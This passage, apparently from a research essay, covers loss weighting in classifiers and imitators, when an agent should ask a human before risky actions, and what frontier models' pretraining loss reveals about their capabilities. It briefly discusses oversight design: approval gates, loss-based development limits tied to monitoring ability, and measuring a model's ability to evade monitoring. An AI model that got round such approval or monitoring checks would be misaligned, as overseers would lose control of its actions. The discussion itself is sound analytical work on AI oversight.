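| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rarer X-ray classes, in proportion to rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
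| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training had the lower weighted loss in every row, by 7% for pneumonia, 27% for cats and 15% for maple trees. In every row except infiltration, the worst neutral run beat the best weighted run. For pneumonia, neutral training was ahead after every pass through the data. The final labels improved less, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they didn't improve at all, because a better probability changes a label only if the probability crosses a threshold.

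The adjustment is essential, because without it the neutral network did worse on pneumonia than the weighted one. The size of the benefit may also depend on the number of classes, since earlier work with only two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, had found only a small effect. Autor and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the complexity of the task, but they did not test a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

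### How weights can discourage learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a classifier learns to tell the classes apart from how it chooses an output given what it has learned. The weights correctly steer the output towards the costly class, but they can also make learning less worthwhile because each new distinction reduces the loss by less.

Suppose half of the patients have a disease, and a visible sign appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Before a neural network learns to see the sign, its best prediction is a 50% chance of disease for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.693 nats. Afterwards it predicts 80% for patients with the sign and 20% for those without it, and the average loss falls by 0.193 nats.

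If the disease has 99 times the weight of health, and the two weights average 1, the network's best output before it learns anything is a 99% probability of disease for everyone. Learning the sign changes this to 99.7% for patients with the sign and 96.1% for those without it, which reduces the loss by only 0.008 nats. In the extreme case where healthy patients have no weight, the network can reach zero loss by diagnosing everyone with the disease, so using the X-ray can't reduce the loss further.

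Part of that drop from 0.193 to 0.008 is a uniform change of scale, which some training algorithms, including Adam, largely cancel. The value of the sign falls from 28% to 15% as a share of the loss that remains once the network has found its best constant output, so the distortion is real but smaller than in the raw figures.

Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can also strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. A weight of 99 has the same effect on the average loss as 99 copies of each weighted example, and a sign of disease is most valuable when the weighted classes are evenly balanced. If only 1% of patients have the disease, this weight balances the classes and raises the value of the sign from 15% of the remaining loss to 28%. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, and the weight raised its share of the weighted total to about 23%. In a choice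 between pneumonia and everything else, that should have encouraged learning. With fifteen classes, the weight also reduces the relative weight of the other fourteen, but the incentive to learn is probably not the whole explanation for the X-ray results.

Another likely cause is noise. The training set contained roughly 200 images labeled as pneumonia, and the weighted network's parameters depended heavily on the peculiarities of those images. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are often more precise, but object that neutral training should then do better even without the adjustment, which it doesn't. This objection is weak because unadjusted probabilities are bound to score badly on a loss that rewards inflated ones. Neutral training could still do better after the adjustment because it estimated the true probabilities more precisely.

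*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares methods for making decisions such as how much stock a shop should order. One method fits a model of demand by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss, and then chooses the best order. Another picks the model parameters that would have led to the cheapest orders on past data. The paper proves that fitting demand first gives better decisions if the true distribution of demand is among the models considered and there is plenty of data, because maximum likelihood makes the most precise use of the data. If none of the models is right, choosing parameters by cost gives better decisions, because it sacrifices accuracy where the decision doesn't depend on it.

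This matches the theory for imitators, in which equal weighting does harm only if the imitator falls short of the demonstrator. The X-ray network was surely an imperfect model of lungs, yet neutral training still did better, so weights are justified only when the model is wrong in a way that they can help with.

### Why weights fade

Including the costs of error in the loss may also have little effect on the final model. Byrd and Lipton found that weighting the loss matters less as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with loss weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs showed no clear relation to the loss weights. Randomly flipping 5% of the training labels didn't restore the effect, since the networks could memorise the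 wrong labels too. However, removing examples of one animal from the training set did change the predictions.

Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters classifies every example correctly. Let z be the model's score for an example, positive if the classification is correct. With two classes, the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) for large z. Once every score is positive, doubling all the parameters of a linear model doubles every score and reduces the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the scores keep growing as long as training continues.

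A weight w changes the loss on an example to

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

which is the same as subtracting ln w from its score. For a weight of 256, that is 5.5. This is a large change when scores are around 5, but only about 1% when they are around 500. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that a linear model ends up with the same boundary whatever the weights, namely the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The weights affect only how fast it gets there. That can still matter in practice, because the guaranteed distance from the final boundary shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

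Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler argument. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies of an example don't move the gap between the classes. They blame the exponential tail of log loss and propose losses that fall more slowly. If the loss is 1/z, where z is the score, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the score by 256, and this effect doesn't become negligible as scores grow. On image datasets, their weighted loss beat weighted log loss by up to 9% in test accuracy.

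When no setting of the parameters fits every example, weights in the loss do affect the parameters that training produces. Xu and colleagues show that they determine the solution on the part of the data that a linear model can't separate. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a common intermediate case, in which developers retrain only the last layer of a large network. Weights still work there, but the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, is too small. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there is one parameter for every five examples, the ratio gives that class a weight of 4, while their formula for squared error gives 7. If the layer has at least twice as many parameters as there are examples of the rarer class, no weight can make the two classes' error rates equal.

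In text, unlike in these problems, the same words can have several correct continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extends the theory to this case, for a model that learns only its final layer and has enough parameters to reproduce the next-token frequencies in its training text. Gradient descent then matches the relative frequencies of the tokens that follow each context. The conditions for this solution don't include how often the context itself occurs. The effect of extra weight on a whole context should therefore fade as training continues, while extra weight on one of its continuations would permanently change the model's probabilities.

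Large language models rarely train for long enough on the same text for this to happen. BERT, an early language model that Byrd and Lipton also tested, needed over 100 passes before the effect of strong weights settled, but developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a language model trained on scarce mathematical text for up to 180 passes reached its peak accuracy at around 50 and then dropped sharply, so a sensible developer would have stopped training much earlier. Weights can help within such limits. *DataFlex* (2026) reviews work in which giving more weight to examples with a high loss made language models learn faster and perform better. However, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that badly chosen weights can destabilise training or make a model generalise less well.

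When the effect of the weights fades only partially, a doctor who uses the network needs to know how far its probabilities already reflect the cost of a missed case, which depends on how long the network trained and with what regularisation. With neutral training, the costs enter through a formula that the doctor can check.

### What an imitator's probabilities mean

These arguments favour neutral training when someone who knows the costs of error makes the final decision. An imitator usually acts without that person, so one that assigns a probability of 0.9 to stopping at a red light will sometimes drive through, whereas a person who knew the costs would use the same probability to stop every time.

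Applying the threshold rule to an imitator's probabilities isn't straightforward either. The X-ray model estimates the probability of a fact about the patient, whereas an imitator estimates the probability that the demonstrator would take a certain action. Suppose the imitator gives braking a probability of 10%. There may be a 10% chance that a child is standing behind a parked van, and every driver who saw the child would brake. Or there may be a pigeon on the road, and one driver in ten brakes for pigeons. The costs of error justify braking only in the first case, but the imitator's probability is the same in both, so multiplying it by 99, as in the X-ray experiment, would make the car brake in both.

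Adjustments after training also can't restore a distinction that the model never learned. If a small driving model doesn't recognise pedestrians and gives braking a probability of 2% everywhere, any threshold makes it brake either always or never. Weights during training might have led it to use its limited capacity differently. This may be why SCRIM's weights helped robots even though the weights on X-rays did harm. SCRIM also weighted situations, while Autor and colleagues weighted labels, which correspond to an imitator's actions. They say that their analysis leaves out sequential settings.

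### Adding a decision stage

The simplest substitute for a decision-maker is to have the imitator always take its most probable action. In language models this is called greedy decoding, and *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) notes that it resembles ordinary classification. It doesn't require knowing how serious each error would be. At the red light, where the imitator gives stopping a 90% probability, this rule makes it stop every time.

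But the most probable action can be the wrong one. If the imitator gives braking for a half-hidden pedestrian a probability of 0.3, it brakes 30% of the time when it samples its actions, and never when it follows the greedy rule of taking the most probable action. The greedy rule can also fail when the imitator's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose drivers at a green light move off at unpredictable moments, with a 5% chance in each tenth of a second. An imitator that samples starts moving after two seconds on average, but one that follows the greedy rule waits forever, because waiting is always the most probable action for the next tenth of a second.

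Estimating value separately comes closer to what the doctor does. A second model estimates Q, the expected outcome of each action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. If braking has a Q of 0.99 and carrying on has a Q of 0.3, the car brakes, even though the imitator gave braking a probability of only 0.3. The imitator's probabilities then serve mainly to limit which actions the system considers. Some limit is useful because estimates for untried actions can be badly wrong, and picking the highest estimate favours overestimates. But a strict limit would exclude a correct action that the imitator had failed to learn.

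This option requires the most knowledge about stakes. Elkan (2001) points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* that when costs differ between cases and are unknown, a system has to estimate them as well as the probabilities. A bank can estimate them mostly from the size of the transaction. Recordings of a driver don't show what would have happened after a different action, so estimating the costs requires recorded outcomes, a simulator or human judgement. Setting training weights requires knowing the stakes only at the recorded steps, but a value estimate has to be right in any situation the imitator meets. However, developers can correct the value estimate without retraining the imitator.

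Deciding when an agent should ask a human to check its work requires less detail about costs. Suppose mistakenly deleting files would cost $5,000, and interrupting someone who would certainly catch the mistake costs $5. By the same arithmetic as for pneumonia, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5/5,000, or 0.1%. This rule requires only rough estimates of the two costs, but the model's probabilities must be reliable near 0.1%, where log loss gives little reward for further improvement.

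Developers can avoid relying on such small probabilities by requiring approval for every deletion or payment. They then need only a list of high-stakes kinds of action, and approval also catches mistakes that the agent makes with complete confidence. The list would miss decisions that look harmless, such as how to interpret an instruction ten steps before a deletion, and an error there would go uncaught unless the person approving the deletion noticed it. The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda needs no list, but it interrupts people over trivial choices too. Requiring approval also works only when there is time to get it, which rules it out for decisions like whether a car should brake for a pedestrian.

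## What the average loss of frontier models shows and hides

Developers of large language models rarely publish the loss their models reach in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this loss for OpenAI's models. He argues that developers should compare models by log-perplexity, the average loss per token, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

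Pachocki's data cover 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but not yet gone through reinforcement learning). OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

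For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A fall of 0.15 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later one.

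### What a fall of 0.15 means

Raising e to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. Pachocki also describes a predictor as a compressor, because a file needs a shorter code when the model assigns it a higher probability. The table converts his figures into both forms.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Average probability of the correct token | Compressed size of 1,000 tokens |
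|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 179 bytes |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 164 bytes |
| 0.76 | First groundbreaking mathematics | 47% | 137 bytes |
| 0.70 | Start of the expected next window | 50% | 126 bytes |

The small drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token adds up to 150 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the later model gives the whole passage a probability about 10^65 times as high.

Easy tokens have almost no loss to remove, so most of the improvement must come from harder ones, just as about a quarter of the tokens produced the fall in TinyLlama's average loss. If 5% of tokens accounted for the whole improvement, their loss would have to fall by 3 nats on average, which is the drop when a token's probability rises from 4% to 80%.

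Predictions at critical steps could improve a lot while barely lowering the average loss. In the earlier example with one critical step in 1,000, fixing that step would lower the average by 0.0007, less than two days' progress at the rate since February 2026. The average could also fall by 0.15 without any change at the critical steps.

### Small changes and new abilities

The results in mathematics are the best reason to think that models with a lower average loss also do better on rare and difficult steps. One bad step can ruin a long proof, so a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the chance of completing it. Suppose a proof has 200 decisive steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It completes the proof 1.8% of the time. If the probability per step rises to 0.995, it completes the proof 37% of the time.

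If those steps make up 1% of the tokens, this improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00015. That is a thousandth of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, but it would make such a proof about 20 times as likely.

An earlier experiment, Du (2024), found a similar pattern on ordinary tests. Across 12 datasets, pretraining loss predicted performance regardless of the size of the model or its training set. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even while they improved on other tasks. A model's average loss can therefore fall for a long time before a particular ability appears. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but is struck by how well it still correlates with perceived performance in practice.

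The connection between 0.76 and new mathematics is weaker evidence than it may appear, since it comes from one company and one sequence of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The models that solve hard problems have usually also gone through reinforcement learning and can reason at length before they answer. Pretraining probably helped, but the loss curve doesn't show how much.

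The fall in average loss may also come mostly from tokens that are hard to predict but matter little. The average falls when a model gets better at predicting function names, just as it does when the model gets better at predicting "<" or "<=" in a check that prevents a crash. A codebase probably contains many more names than crucial comparisons.

### Similar loss, different abilities

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

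Part of this similarity might come from OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. A later model that also scored 0.91 would then be predicting the code better than GPT-4.

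That problem shouldn't affect comparisons between models that use the same tokenizer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki with the company's loss curve. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists scores from Kaplan's article, including those on AECI, an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
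|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out long reasoning before they answer. Both score far higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and o3 also scores higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 has a lower loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140, respectively.

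In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their loss doesn't fall. In November 2026 he measured the tokenizer-independent log-perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a linear formula that uses this log-perplexity and a model's release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

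At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was nearly the same for log-perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other data. This partly answers a criticism of OpenAI's chart, that newer models may score better simply because their training emphasised code.

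The release date in Ivanov's formula stands in for everything that improved over time apart from average loss. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but two base models with the same average loss could also differ in where they make their errors. One might be better at predicting variable names, and the other at predicting the choices that make a program work. The second would be a better starting point for further training, and its advantage would appear in Ivanov's formula as progress at fixed loss. His data can't separate these causes because he compares the capabilities of finished models, not of their base models.

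### Trends that bend at different times

Capability growth and the fall in loss also sped up at different times. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the ECI, found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was falling slowly. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. When the loss began to fall much faster in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend.

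On 5 December, METR published a research note with a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens. These abilities can improve at different times. On both capability indices, a model can write as much as it needs, so one that makes better use of long reasoning can score higher even if its base model's loss has barely changed. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

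Suppose a model makes a decisive choice correctly with probability 0.7. If it checks each attempt, catches 90% of its mistakes, and never rejects a correct attempt, each try has a 0.7 probability of producing a correct choice that it accepts and a 0.03 probability of producing a wrong one that it accepts. If it retries until it accepts a choice, it ends up correct 0.7/0.73, or about 96%, of the time, even though its probability of choosing correctly on the first try is still 0.7.

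This helps explain why log loss can underestimate what a model can do. It also limits what we can infer about critical steps from a high capability score, because a model can correct a wrong line in a calculation but cannot always undo a wrong action. A software agent that reasons before it deletes a folder may catch its mistake in time, but checking afterwards may be too late.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden fall in loss. This commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research around March 2026. If that is right, part of the acceleration is catching up, and the current rate may not last. Anthropic's curve fits this account reasonably well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026,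 but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because it had kept declining in earlier years.

### Loss as a limit on development

The mismatch between loss and capability matters for Pachocki's policy proposal, in which developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

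Kaplan supports shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool. It helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that, because of this independence, it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. The second, oaoage reports, is that developers can change the number by altering the training set-up or the test format.

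Ivanov gives an extreme example of how poorly average loss can reflect a model's capability. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite log-perplexity on any text that contains one, but could otherwise be very capable.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, who argued that imitators probably would not cause extinction, would have a similar reason to worry, because a limit would restrict the part of training that imitates people and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Ivanov estimates that, if his results apply to the leading closed models, a cap on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He thinks even that might be worthwhile.

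Anthropic proposes combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover some consequential behaviour that loss doesn't measure, but they wouldn't show whether a model has learned to make a particular decision reliably unless one of the tests included it.

### The probability of a particular mistake

Even without reinforcement learning, a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. Researchers can predict pretraining loss quite accurately from a model's scale, but test scores are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and traces part of the difficulty to the steps that turn log loss into a score. Each step weakens the statistical relationship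 with scale.

The main problem is that when a model answers a multiple-choice question by choosing its most probable option, its score depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers.

| | Probability of the right answer | Highest probability of a wrong answer | Log loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Right |
| Second model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Wrong |

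The second model has a lower loss because it gives the right answer a higher probability, but it concentrates nearly all its remaining probability on one mistake. To predict scores at a larger scale, researchers therefore also need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these probabilities might follow scaling laws that researchers could find.

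At critical steps too, log loss depends only on the probability the model gave the demonstrator's action, not on how it divided the rest among other actions. Suppose a software agent gives "ask for permission" a probability of 0.9. It might divide the remaining 0.1 between harmless actions, such as listing the files, or give all of it to deleting them. If the demonstrator asked for permission, the log loss is 0.105 in both cases.

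### What an average over code leaves out

Pachocki's figures measure how well models predict one company's code, and nobody has published frontier losses separated by the stakes of each step. At an average of 0.76, the limit L/p allows a loss of 760 nats on one token in 1,000, so the average puts practically no constraint on the loss at a rare critical choice. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small sample can be enough to estimate an average but contain too few examples of any particular rare decision.

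The average also includes the programmers' own unpredictability. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable loss if a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.60 on this code, but only about a quarter if it would have a loss of 0.30. Without an estimate of that minimum, the average doesn't show how close these models are to having learned everything in the code, let alone whether the remaining errors are at steps that matter.

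Tests of released models can't settle this either, because reinforcement learning may have corrected decisions that pretraining left unreliable, or made others worse. Base models would provide a cleaner comparison. A developer could collect bug fixes from held-out code, which include both the faulty token and its replacement, and group them by the damage each bug could have caused. The developer could then test whether successive base models shift probability from the faulty token to the correct one as quickly for serious bugs as for trivial bugs of similar difficulty.
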